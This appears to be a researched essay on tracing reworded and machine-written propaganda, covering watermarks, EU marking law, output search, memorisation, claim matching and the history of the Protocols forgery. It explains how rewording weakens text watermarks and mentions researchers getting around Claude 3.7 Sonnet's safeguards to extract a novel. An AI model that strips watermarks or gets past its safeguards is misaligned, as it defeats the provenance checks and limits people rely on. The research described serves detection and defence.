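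In text without the watermark, the figure would be 50 per cent. A watermarked text with 400 such choices should contain about 250 ones, compared with about 200 in an unmarked text. The unmarked total would usually vary by about 10 by chance, so 250 is very strong evidence of a watermark. With 100 choices, the totals would be about 63 and 50, and the unmarked total would usually vary by about 5. This evidence is much weaker, which is why watermarks work poorly on short texts. The real method holds many of these contests for each word, so it gets more evidence from the same text.

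Rewording removes the pattern gradually. If half of the 400 choices no longer follow the key, the expected number of ones falls to 225. Changing one word can affect several choices, because the key also uses the words before each choice. Anthropic says light editing will probably leave some of the watermark, while replacing every word will remove it.

A watermark also needs words that the model could have chosen differently. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the key cannot affect the choice. Names and figures therefore carry almost none of the pattern. Metales and colleagues used these same details to link reworded articles to their originals, so their method could complement watermarking. The watermark can show that a particular model was involved, and the names and figures can help to find the source.

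### How well watermarks survive rewording

In PAN's 2026 watermarking competition, the teams' programs added watermarks to existing political speeches. The organisers then altered the speeches in ways the teams did not know in advance, and the programs had to identify which ones still had a watermark. According to PAN's *Text Watermarking* (2026), the winning program reached a balanced accuracy of 0.824, the average of its success rates on marked and unmarked texts. The baseline, an established method called KGW, reached 0.720.

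Guessing would score 0.5, so 0.824 is only moderately good. If the winner made both kinds of mistake equally often, it would miss 18 per cent of the marked speeches and wrongly flag 18 per cent of the unmarked ones. That many false alarms would make it useless for accusing anyone. The results may not apply to SynthID-Text, however, because the winner added its watermark to finished speeches, while SynthID-Text adds one as a model writes. The winner had to keep the speaker's meaning and also kept nearly all the wording, which left little room for a pattern.

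Researchers are also trying to build watermarks that survive paraphrase. Some carry a message as a string of ones and zeros, which could identify the model or even the user's account. *PURA* (2026) reports that in tests with DIPPER, two earlier methods with 30-bit messages had match rates near zero, while its own method still recovered more than 85 per cent of the bits in a 36-bit message.

If PURA has an 85 per cent chance of reading each bit of a 36-bit message correctly, independently of the others, its chance of reading all 36 correctly is 0.85³⁶, or about 0.3 per cent. Without a way to correct the errors, the message could not reliably identify a user. It would still be good evidence of a watermark, because PURA would get about 31 bits right, while random guessing would get only about 18.

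*PASA* (2026) describes another watermark, which links its pattern to the meaning of the text instead of the exact words, so swapping in a synonym does less damage. PASA detected paraphrased text better than SynthID-Text and the other methods in its comparison. But *EntroBench* (2026) found that ordinary editing by users who aren't trying to hide anything can substantially weaken a watermark's signal.

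### Which models have watermarks

As of December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all of the company's current models and several older ones, wherever people use them. Anthropic lets regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other groups apply to use its detector, which is not yet open to the public.

A positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. It does not identify the user or the source. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a translated human article carries the full watermark. Proofreading can also be enough to trigger detection, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), although correcting a few commas would normally leave too little of the watermark to detect.

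Other companies have done less to mark text. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's marking was mainly for images and audio. OpenAI has nevertheless signed the EU code, as have Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the part for AI providers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not among them. GoLaxy, the Chinese company in the leaked documents, reportedly used a DeepSeek model.

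A watermark does not help if the propagandist controls the program that chooses the words. Companies such as Anthropic run their models on their own computers, so users cannot turn the watermark off. Anyone who downloads a model decides how to run it and has no reason to add a watermark. CopyCop's operators probably use an altered version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Even if Meta found a way to build a permanent watermark into its models, copies already downloaded would not have it.

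### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that a computer can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law published by the Council of the EU (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

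The extra time has run out. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Marking is a legal duty, but the code of practice that explains how to do it is voluntary. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply, while others must convince the authorities in another way. Under the code, images and most files should carry both a watermark and digitally signed information attached to the file. Plain text cannot carry attached information, so it needs only a watermark.

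The code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, puts this at roughly 150 words and quotes one of the code's chairs as saying that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. The threshold makes technical sense, but it exempts nearly all posts like those in the AIPasta study. A propagandist could use a compliant model to reword thousands of such posts without having to watermark any of them.

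For longer texts, investigators currently have to run the text through each company's detector separately. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, notes that the code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors or indicate in the content which one to use. Running many detectors increases the risk of a false match. If 20 companies each have a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked texts, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked text is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent.

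A separate rule requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless, as the European Commission explains, a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Honest publishers will mostly comply or qualify for the exemption, but the operators of a fake newspaper already lie about who they are and have little reason to disclose that they used AI.

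### Searching a company's stored output

Krishna and colleagues showed that rewording defeats detectors, and proposed that companies store what their models write and search it when someone submits a suspicious text. This turns detection into source retrieval, with the model's own output as the candidate corpus. If someone rewords an article the model wrote, the reworded version can still be compared with the stored original.

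In a test on 15 million stored texts from one model, searching by similarity of meaning and of wording found between 80 and 97 per cent of the reworded texts, depending on the test, while wrongly matching 1 per cent of human-written ones. Thorough rewording may remove a watermark, but the reworded text can still be compared with the stored original.

A collection of fifteen million texts is small compared with ChatGPT's output. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, and at that rate it would produce fifteen million answers in about nine minutes. A larger collection contains more texts that resemble a given article by chance, such as answers to other people's questions about the same event. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues also found in 2023 that rewording a text repeatedly made this kind of search much less reliable.

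The loss of privacy would be considerable, because a company would have to keep the private letters, medical questions and unpublished drafts of people who have done nothing wrong. Keeping such records was contentious in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, in which a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices, and the obligation ended that September.

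The EU code leaves such records optional. The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft had required them "where necessary". In the final version, a company that keeps records for this purpose may store only the output, must delete it after use and must give users control over what it keeps. Under the European Commission's text, the measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts.

This protects users, but it limits what the records can show about a text's origin. In the DC Weekly case, a record of the output could have shown that a model wrote an article, but only the prompt would have contained the Fox News report that the operators wanted reworded. Some companies keep prompts for a time to look for misuse, but outside investigators cannot search them.

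The investigator also may not know which company to ask, since rewording can hide the signs of a particular model. If the operators ran the model themselves, no company has a copy.

### Finding training text in a model's output

If a model produces propaganda without a source text in the prompt, some of the wording may come from its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in April 2025, lets anyone check for this. It works with the institute's OLMo models because the institute publishes everything it trained them on. The training data for its largest model at the time contained about 4.6 trillion tokens.

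OLMoTrace uses a prebuilt index to search all this text within seconds. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the program goes to the middle of the list, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, discards the other half, and repeats. Narrowing 4.6 trillion entries to one takes about 42 steps.

The program looks for the longest runs of words in the model's answer that also occur exactly in the training data. Many of these are stock phrases, so it multiplies the frequencies of the words in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest results, which are long or contain rare words. "God Vishnu" would be more likely to be kept than "at the end of the". The program then finds documents that contain the remaining runs, ranks them with BM25 and shows them to the user.

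OLMoTrace needs exact matches, so it has the same weakness as the older plagiarism programs. If an OLMo model had learned Joly's sentence about Vishnu and reworded it as the forger did, the program could match at most "god Vishnu", which probably appears in thousands of documents about Hinduism. A rewording like those in the AIPasta study might match nothing except common phrases.

A match does not show that the model took the phrase from that document either, because the same words may occur in many others or the model may have put them together itself. The institute presents the results as documents containing the same words, without claiming that they caused the output.

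In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how much of a whole book a model can reproduce. They gave models short passages from books and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. The share was far smaller for most of the other books they tried. Popularity probably explains much of the difference, since people quote and copy famous books all over the internet.

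In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported a similar experiment on commercial models. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a model reproduces in long passages and in the right order, allowing for small differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the same novel and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent, but only after the researchers got around its safeguards. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 per cent. All four models have since been replaced, and the researchers used different settings for each, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies.

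Like alignment, this measure still works when a few words are changed, but it is not designed for cases where a model keeps a book's ideas and rewords the text throughout.

These results make it plausible that a model could reproduce parts of the Protocols from memory. Joly's satire is much less common online, so a model might reproduce the forgery more accurately than its source. Researchers could test for memorization of both texts with Cooper and colleagues' method. A positive result would show that a model could supply a passage from memory, but not that it did so for a particular article. The operators could have pasted the old text into the prompt instead.

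OLMoTrace also works only because one institute chose to publish everything, and a propagandist is free to use another model.

### Honest machine writing and handmade propaganda

A perfect detector of machine-written text might flag a famine report that a charity had translated with a model, or an article by a reporter who had used one to correct grammar in a second language, depending on how much the model had changed. It would not flag the Protocols or the articles that DC Weekly had copied word for word.

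Detecting machine authorship would be a poor way to filter out propaganda. Suppose a collection of 10,000 articles includes 3,000 written with a model and 100 pieces of propaganda, half of them written with a model. A flawless detector would flag all 3,000 machine-written articles, of which 50, or 1.7 per cent, would be propaganda, and would miss the 50 pieces of propaganda written by people. The percentage would fall further as honest writers used models more, even if the propaganda didn't change.

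Machine authorship is more useful as evidence when a publisher has said who wrote the text. DC Weekly credited its articles to journalists who did not exist, and the French sites used the names of real ones. Evidence that a model wrote hundreds of articles under one real reporter's name would be a good reason to ask that reporter whether they had ever seen them.

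## Matching repeated claims when the wording no longer matches

A person or a language model may repeat an accusation from the Protocols without copying it from any single document. An investigator can still ask whether the accusation is old and who else is making it.

Claim matching links a statement to an equivalent claim that fact-checkers have already examined. Narrative tracking groups articles that tell the same story and follows each group over time. Both usually compare texts by meaning, using embeddings.

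### Finding a claim that someone has already checked

*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to match social media posts to claims that fact-checkers had examined. In one example, someone argues in a German post that voters accept a "foreign administration" by voting, and that an "occupier statute" would become invalid if turnout fell below 50 per cent. A fact-checker had linked the post to the claim "Germany is an occupied country." The writer never states this claim directly, but the argument depends on it.

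For each post, a program returned ten claims and succeeded if at least one was correct.

| Method | Post and claim in the same language | Post and claim usually in different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 96% | 86% |
| BM25, after translation into English | 81% | 60% |

BM25 matches texts by the words they share, so its result of 81 per cent suggests that many posts kept names or other terms from the claim. Real users wrote the posts, and the organisers did not reword them to make matching harder.

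Translation made little difference. One leading team translated everything into English, used embeddings to pick the 50 nearest claims, and had a language model reorder them. Another compared the original texts in a single step. Both scored 93.8 per cent within one language. Across languages, the team that skipped translation scored slightly higher, at 82 per cent against 81.

The size of the list mattered more. The best team succeeded with 99.5 per cent of Thai posts, where it had 583 claims to choose from, and 91.6 per cent of English posts, where it had 145,287. Every post had a correct answer in the list, so the competition never tested the programs on claims that nobody had checked. In the mixed-language test, 44 per cent of the correct pairs joined a Hindi post to an English claim, so the result is weak evidence about most other language combinations. However, an inspection of the older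 dataset behind the competition found many correct links missing, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

### Following a story across thousands of websites

In *Specious Sites*, Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2023) followed 1,334 websites that earlier researchers and fact-checkers had labelled unreliable. Their system collected 1.9 million articles between January and November 2022. Because one article often covers several subjects, the system split the articles into passages of at most 100 words. It then turned each of the 25 million passages into an embedding.

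The program then sorted the passages into clusters by comparing each one with the centre of every existing cluster. If the cosine similarity to the nearest centre was at least 0.60, the passage joined that cluster. Otherwise it started a new one, so nobody had to decide in advance how many stories there were. The program recalculated the centres and repeated the process. It labelled each cluster with its most distinctive words and a machine-written summary, and counted the articles day by day.

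This produced 52,036 narratives. One was the Russian claim that Nazis controlled Ukraine. The number of articles on it jumped on 8 February 2022, 16 days before the invasion. The researchers had removed clusters with fewer than 25 articles and those where one site supplied at least half of the passages. This filter removes authors' biographies, but it would also remove a false story that one fake newspaper had just planted.

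When the researchers checked 30 clusters by hand, 98.9 per cent of the passages belonged where the program had put them. The check did not measure how many passages the program had wrongly left out. Passages in the same cluster can also differ more than the cut-off suggests. Their average similarity to the centre was 0.688. If the centre is the average of the cluster's passages, two passages picked at random have a similarity of about 0.688², or 0.47, on average.

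Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, extended the system to 4,076 websites, half of them rated reliable. They found 146,212 stories in 29 million articles, and 62.5 per cent of the stories appeared on both reliable and unreliable sites. The fact that a site covered a story is therefore poor evidence of what its publishers wanted readers to believe.

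Neither study shows who invented a story. In the 2023 study, a site "originates" a narrative if it published an article on the first day the narrative appears in the data, so several sites can originate the same one. The 2025 study estimates who copied whom from the order and timing of publication, and assumes that exactly one other site influenced each publisher. The average delay was 38 days, long enough for a site to hear a story elsewhere. Timing is more useful with other evidence. It helped the researchers notice 338 supposedly local news sites that turned out to have the same owner and publish largely the same text.

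In *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, Hanley and Durumeric (2025) separated stories from broader topics and themes by training a model to put general information in the first part of an embedding and details in the rest. The first 192 numbers are for matching themes (F1 score 0.849), the first 384 for topics (0.816) and all 768 for individual stories (0.795).

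Their training data is unusually relevant to reworded propaganda. They had GPT-4o rewrite each article in three other styles, to teach the model that rewordings tell the same story. They also replaced the names in 10,000 articles and labelled the results only "somewhat similar" to the originals. If a propagandist changed the country and the enemy in an article, the model should therefore match the topic but treat the new version as a different story. Themes are broader still, and one in the BBC's 2023 articles had the keywords "ukraine", "russia" and "gaza".

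### A post about the press and the banks

Suppose someone posts: "The same hidden few control the newspapers and the banks. They tell you what to think and then lend you the money." This theme is common. Among the stories covered most by unreliable sites in the 2025 study by Hanley and colleagues, the largest included 9,094 articles. Its summary was a warning about the "Deep State" and far-left communists in government, the media, education and big business.

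A program that matched claims and themes could link the post to any of these:

| Possible match | What it shares with the post | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Joly's satire (1864) | One power controls the press and public borrowing | The villain is a ruler who resembles Napoleon III |
| Goedsche's novel *Biarritz* (1868) | A secret council uses gold and newspapers | It is openly fiction |
| The Protocols (1903) | A secret council plans to control newspapers and government finances | The plotters are Jewish leaders |
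| "Deep State" articles (2022–23) | A hidden group influences the media and business | The summary names communists and no banks |
| A report on an investor who owns a newspaper and a bank | One owner has both | It may be true |

The link to the Protocols would not show that the post derives from them. The post's author could have got the idea from Goedsche's scene or a later version of it, from a recent video, or from general resentment of rich people.

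Suppose 40 per cent of conspiracy posts based on the Protocols mention the press and the banks together, and 20 per cent of other conspiracy posts do too. The likelihood ratio is then 2, compared with 3,000 in the invented Vishnu example, so the match would only double the odds that a post came from the Protocols.

Claim matching also loses details that could show that a post derives from the Protocols. Fact-checkers usually reduce a claim to one sentence, such as "A secret group controls the media and the banks." If the post had compared the press to Vishnu or included the calculation about the 5 per cent loan, the summary would probably leave that out. To trace the post's origin, an investigator has to compare the full text with the Protocols passage by passage.

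The match can still help a moderator or journalist find an existing fact-check and learn that the accusation has a long antisemitic history. But the post does not mention Jews, so someone has to judge from the rest of the account whether the "hidden few" is a code word for them.

### Critics repeat the claim too

Historians, reporters and fact-checkers have to repeat a claim to discuss it, so a program that looks only for the claim will flag them along with the people who believe it. Graves's 1921 articles, for example, quoted the Protocols at length, so they would match the text more closely than most modern propaganda does.

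Narrative tracking can, by design, group passages that take opposing positions. Hanley and colleagues cite two passages that their 2023 system counts as the same narrative. One reports that the search of Donald Trump's Mar-a-Lago estate was part of an investigation into classified records. The other says the FBI raided the estate to "terrorize" Joe Biden's chief rival. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) similarly found that Russian and Ukrainian state media covered Crimea from opposite positions.

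The 2025 system therefore added stance detection, which estimates whether a passage is for, against or neutral towards something. This did not fully solve the problem. When Hanley and colleagues mapped the spread of anti-vaccine stories, the reliable site that seemed most influenced by them was Science-Based Medicine, which often quotes anti-vaccine claims. The system classifies passages of up to 100 words separately, so it may process a quoted anti-vaccine claim without the rebuttal in the next paragraph. It also measures the attitude towards a noun, such as "vaccine", instead of towards a claim. Someone who believes the post about the press and the banks could therefore count as "against" the media, and so could a critic who blames newspapers for spreading such theories.

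*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured such errors on replies that people wrote to challenge hate speech and misinformation. One reply begins, "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". GPT-4 wrongly labelled 9 per cent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10 per cent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective, a widely used service for scoring comments, labelled 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech as toxic.

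GPT-4 made the most mistakes on replies defending Jews, flagging 12 per cent of them as hateful, compared with less than 1 per cent of those defending migrants. Among replies to misinformation, it wrongly flagged 25 per cent of those with quotation marks and 10 per cent of those without, although probably only about 20 replies had quotation marks.

Newer models still confuse discussing a narrative with supporting it. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and judged whether each supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative, which only 18 per cent did. GPT-5.4 found 69 per cent of the supporting pages, but 27 per cent of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative. The smaller GPT-5-nano found 76 per cent, but 35 per cent of its flags were wrong. The coders found the task hard too. When two of them disagreed, a third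 decided in 62 per cent of cases that the page did not support the narrative.

These figures imply that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about 5.5 per cent of the pages that did not support a narrative. In a collection of 1,000 pages, 20 of which supported a narrative, it would find about 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 54 others, so roughly four out of five flags would be false.

A developer can reduce false accusations by accepting that the classifier will miss more. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (2026) reports precision from 0.87 to 1.00 for 13 conspiracy theories on social media, but recall from 0.36 to 0.94. Recall was lowest for theories about Democrats, where almost every flag was correct but the classifier missed nearly two-thirds of the posts.

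### Teaching a program to recognise a rebuttal

Gligorić and colleagues revised their instructions to GPT-4 to explain the difference between using harmful words and mentioning them, give examples and ask for step-by-step reasoning. False flags fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent for replies to hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 per cent for replies to misinformation, but the model missed slightly more of the real hate speech and misinformation. The explanation alone reduced the false-flag rates only to 5.4 and 7.3 per cent.

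In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) also found that definitions have a limited effect. They gave moderation programs and general language models 300 posts containing slurs. Some posts were hostile, and in others members of the group concerned used the slurs with pride. Only systems that take their rules from the prompt could be steered, and explicit definitions changed the models' reasons more than their decisions.

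Tonneau and colleagues suggest making a model quote the passage that endorses a narrative before it gives its verdict. They did not test this, but it would at least give a human reviewer a specific passage to check.

Developers can also limit which publishers they monitor. Quelle and colleagues' monitoring system compares each new claim with all earlier ones. It covers only state-linked outlets and accounts, so it should pick up few outside critics. But a list of known propagandists misses anyone who repeats their claims elsewhere. When Tonneau and colleagues tried a list of propaganda websites on their search results, it caught only 35 per cent of the supporting pages. It missed, for example, a commentary in the German daily *taz* that argued sanctions against Russia were hurting Europe instead.

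Propagandists can also imitate critics. Gligorić and colleagues warn that a writer can use quotation to hide their own views. The French article about Ghislaine Maxwell combined antisemitic motifs with disclaimers, and a program trained to exempt texts with such disclaimers might not flag it.

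## What exposing the source does to belief

The Times expected Graves's discovery to end belief in the Protocols, and its leading article of 18 August 1921 declared that the "legend may be allowed to pass into oblivion". But Graves thought anti-Jewish feeling was older than the Protocols and would outlast them. He blamed them for persuading "mostly well-to-do people" that a secret society of Jews was behind every recent sign of discontent among the poor.

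### What changed

The British press changed its position quickly. In May 1920 The Times wondered where the text's "uncanny note of prophecy" came from, and fifteen months later it called the text a forgery. Two days after Graves's last article, The Spectator (1921) agreed that the Protocols "are not what they profess to be". It reminded readers that it had called the supposed plan "a piece of malignant lunacy" the year before, but omitted that, as Hagemeister notes, it had also called the text "brilliant" in its depravity and "one of the most remarkable productions of their kind".

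Nobody polled the two papers' readers, so it is unknown how many of them changed their minds too.

Henry Ford, the American car maker, took much longer. In 1920 his newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, began a series of antisemitic articles that quoted freely from the Protocols. The book version, *The International Jew*, sold half a million copies, according to Arab News' *Proven false 100 years ago, antisemitic 'Protocols' document is still being exploited* (2021). Early in 1921, before Graves had seen Joly's book, Ford said that the only statement he cared to make about the Protocols was that "they fit in with what is going on".

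Ford apologised in 1927 and closed the newspaper, but denied personal responsibility for the articles. Graves's evidence was six years old by then, but a libel suit by Aaron Sapiro was new. Sapiro was a lawyer whom the newspaper had accused of leading a Jewish plot to control American farming. The apology is therefore better evidence of the effect of a lawsuit than of a text comparison. The apology also came too late to recall the book. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *An Antisemitic Conspiracy* reports that the book was translated into at least 16 languages and inspired Nazi leaders, including Hitler.

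### The Bern trial

In June 1933 Swiss Nazis sold a German edition of the Protocols at a political meeting in Bern. Swiss Jewish organisations sued under a law on cinemas and immoral literature, which was a poor fit for the case. Hagemeister writes that their true aim was to prove in court that the text was fake. In May 1935 the judge ruled that the Protocols were a forgery and a plagiarism, called them "ridiculous nonsense" and fined two of the five defendants.

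In November 1937 a higher court acquitted both men. The judges held that the Protocols were political writing, which the law on immoral literature did not cover. The presiding judge added that the forgery was beyond question and regretted that the law gave Jews so little protection from such texts.

The Nazi Party's publishing house presented the outcome of the appeal as a victory. In Calvin University's translation, *Introduction to 1938 Nazi edition of The Protocols*, the publisher tells German readers that "Truth and justice triumphed" and that the outcome had reduced the suspicion that the text was forged. Yet the same introduction reports that the appeal judge had called the question of forgery irrelevant to the case, so his ruling was not evidence for or against forgery.

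The museum and Arab News describe the 1935 verdict without mentioning the appeal. This is risky because someone who knows only about the conviction has no answer ready when a believer brings up the acquittal. The first ruling also had a weakness that believers could attack, because the plaintiffs' account of the forgery's origin relied on their paid witness, du Chayla.

### Editions after the exposure

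The exposure did not stop publication of the Protocols in Germany. According to the museum, the Nazi Party's publisher issued 22 editions between 1919 and 1938. That count seems to include another firm's printings, because the party acquired the rights only in 1929, according to the 1938 introduction. Hagemeister reports that six German editions had sold out by the end of 1920, so more than a quarter of the 22 probably came out before Graves's articles. In a note on the translation, Calvin University guesses that the total print run was "surely in the millions", but says the number of copies is unknown.

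In 1943, after Germany had murdered millions of Jews, its occupation authorities were still publishing the Protocols in Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian.

The text also spread to new countries after the war. Arab News cites a count of 102 publications in Turkey between 1946 and 2008, as a book or newspaper series, compared with three before 1946. Some recent editions blame Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001 or for Covid-19. In an American poll from June 2021, 49 per cent of those who believed the QAnon conspiracy theory also believed the Protocols. Many people who repeat the accusations no longer quote the text. Rathje studied 200 posts from German conspiracy pages on Facebook and found that the writers used coded language to point readers towards the idea of a Jewish world conspiracy.

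The museum concludes that exposing the Protocols after the Holocaust "failed to lessen the book's power". The number of editions cannot show this, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the exposure.

### "It explains nothing"

Lord Sydenham, a former governor of Bombay, dismissed the discovery in a letter published in The Spectator on 27 August 1921. The parallels did not surprise him. He wrote that the Protocols were "obviously a compilation", that Nesta Webster had already printed parallel columns, and that people might well find more sources. He cared instead about the "deadly accuracy of the forecasts", which nothing written in 1865 could affect.

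Many of the forecasts in the Protocols come from Joly's portrait of an actual dictator. Later governments used the same methods, so a text that copied the portrait was bound to look prophetic. The forecasts' apparent success is about as likely if a forger copied Joly as if Jewish leaders wrote the plan, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it is little evidence for either explanation.

Sydenham also used a double standard. He held that some fifty paraphrased paragraphs explained nothing, yet he accepted a vague resemblance as proof of a plot. He quoted a sentence in which Theodor Herzl, the founder of political Zionism, wrote that Jews become revolutionaries when they sink and gain a "terrible power of the purse" when they rise, and he called it "plainly an echo" of the Protocols. Herzl was explaining why people hated Jews, and his sentence shares no distinctive wording with any passage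 Sydenham cited.

The Nazi edition of 1938 made the same argument at greater length. Its introduction said that nobody could research the origin of the Protocols because the archives were in Soviet Russia, so it would examine their "accuracy" instead. But comparing the Protocols with Joly's book required no archive. The introduction then matched passages to events in Germany, such as the Elders' plan to let everyone vote to the democratic constitution of 1919, whose main author, Hugo Preuß, was Jewish. But socialists and liberals all over Europe had demanded universal suffrage, and Napoleon III had used a vote open to nearly all French men to approve his dictatorship.

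### Joly as a conspirator

Other believers have accepted that the Protocols match Joly's satire, but claimed he was part of the plot. In the usual version, he was secretly a Jew, and his satire revealed the Elders' plan decades before Nilus did.

Joly's book does not fit this story, because it attacked Napoleon III and its only remark about Jews is an insult. Even if Joly had been Jewish, his book was a published satire, whereas Nilus had presented the Protocols as the record of a secret meeting.

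Believers could also have made this reply about the author of any other book Mr. X. had found. Hitler reasoned similarly in *Mein Kampf*, where he called the *Frankfurter Zeitung*'s repeated statements that the Protocols were a forgery "the best proof that they are authentic". A newspaper would be at least as likely to deny a false plot as a genuine one, so its denials are not evidence that the Protocols are authentic.

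### "Inner truth"

Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that he thought the Protocols were a forgery, but added, "I believe in the inner, but not the factual, truth". The Italian writer Julius Evola similarly argued in a late-1930s edition that the text's authenticity mattered less than its truthfulness.

*Believing in "Inner Truth"* (Bytwerk, 2015) concludes that most leading Nazis knew the Protocols were spurious. They were already convinced that an international Jewish conspiracy existed and found the text useful for persuading others. Comparing the Protocols with their source could not change their minds, because their belief did not depend on the document.

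But once someone admits that the document is a forgery, any "inner truth" needs other proof. The party's publishers seem to have understood this, since their 1938 introduction still called the Protocols an "incriminating document". A text can incriminate its supposed authors only if they wrote it. Leaders who privately accepted only the inner truth were still presenting the public with a factual claim, which Graves's evidence refuted.

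### Does attacking the source work?

Recent experiments generally find that corrections help, though often only a little. People who write about the Protocols sometimes suggest instead that debunking makes matters worse. Facing History & Ourselves, in *The Myth of a Jewish Conspiracy*, tells school students that efforts to debunk a lie "often leave more people convinced of its truth", citing an older study, from 2010.

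Graves's articles attacked the source of a text more than its claims. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested these two approaches separately and together. They had 292 Americans read five invented news reports, including one in which a health researcher recommends a drug for the menopause. In some versions a doctor said the claim was false, in others the doctor revealed that the drug's maker had paid the researcher, and some included both statements.

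Exposing the researcher's financial motive made readers rely less on the claim when they answered questions about it. Correcting the claim worked better, and doing both worked best. However, every version with a criticism also told readers to disregard the claim, so the experiment did not test the effect of exposing the motive by itself. Readers also answered the questions only minutes later, and none of them had believed in the invented drug beforehand. In a second experiment, pointing to a poor record of accuracy worked less well against a news outlet than against a person.

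People who already know a conspiracy theory may react differently. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting fire with fire*, told participants that somebody was spreading the theory on purpose. In the first of two experiments, with 720 people, some read about an EU investigation that found Russia, China and Iran were secretly spreading false stories about Covid-19 vaccines. The second, with 1,077 people, was about claims that climate change is a hoax. The messages made participants more likely to believe that others were spreading such theories deliberately, but did not reduce belief in the theories. Lord Sydenham similarly accepted that the Protocols were a compilation but went on believing their contents.

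Nobody appears to have tested what happens when readers learn that a text was copied, but Ecker and colleagues' design could be adapted to do so. One group of people who believe in a Jewish plot would see the Protocols beside the Joly text it copied, a second would read a factual rebuttal, a third would get both, and a fourth would read something unrelated.

### Conversations with an AI

The largest measured effects come from studies in which a language model argues with people about a conspiracy theory they believe. In the first, published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe one such theory and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Information 'Debunker' Chatbot Draws Attention* (2024), belief fell by 20 per cent on average.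 The effect remained two months later.

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tried the method on beliefs much closer to the Protocols. They recruited 1,224 American adults who thought at least one of six antisemitic theories was more likely true than false. One of the six was that a secretive group "with significant Jewish influence" controls governments and media worldwide. The participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. Another talked to the model about working from home. The third also talked to it about working from home, then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

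The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation and 9.3 points more than the bare message. This implies that the bare message reduced belief by only about 4 points more than the unrelated conversation.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the reason in two further experiments, with 2,193 people in total, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The model's effect did not clearly change when it announced a goal of persuading people, presented the exchange as a debate or kept its answers short, although the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. The model had much less effect when it could not use evidence and arguments, even though it still told people that the theory was false.

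| What believers received | Fall in belief, in points out of 100 | Measured against | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about an antisemitic theory | 13.1 | Unrelated conversation | Rabb and colleagues |
| Message calling the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory | About 4 | Unrelated conversation | Rabb and colleagues |
| Conversation about any conspiracy theory | 13.1 | Unrelated conversation | Costello and colleagues |
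| One message answering the person's own reasons | 10.3 | Unrelated conversation | Costello and colleagues |
| Conversation with facts | 10.9 | The same people beforehand | Costello and colleagues |
| Conversation without facts | 3.8 | The same people beforehand | Costello and colleagues |

The single message is the closest of these to a newspaper article, and it had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect. But the model wrote each message to answer one person's reasons. The experiment did not test giving everyone the same article, so it doesn't show how well that would work.

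Tailoring may matter a good deal for antisemitic theories, because believers give very different reasons. In Rabb and colleagues' study, 44 per cent of the claims that participants made to support the theory that Jews control governments and media came from only one person each. Comparing the Protocols with Joly's book would answer a believer who cites the Protocols, but it would be irrelevant to one who cites a particular banker's religion.

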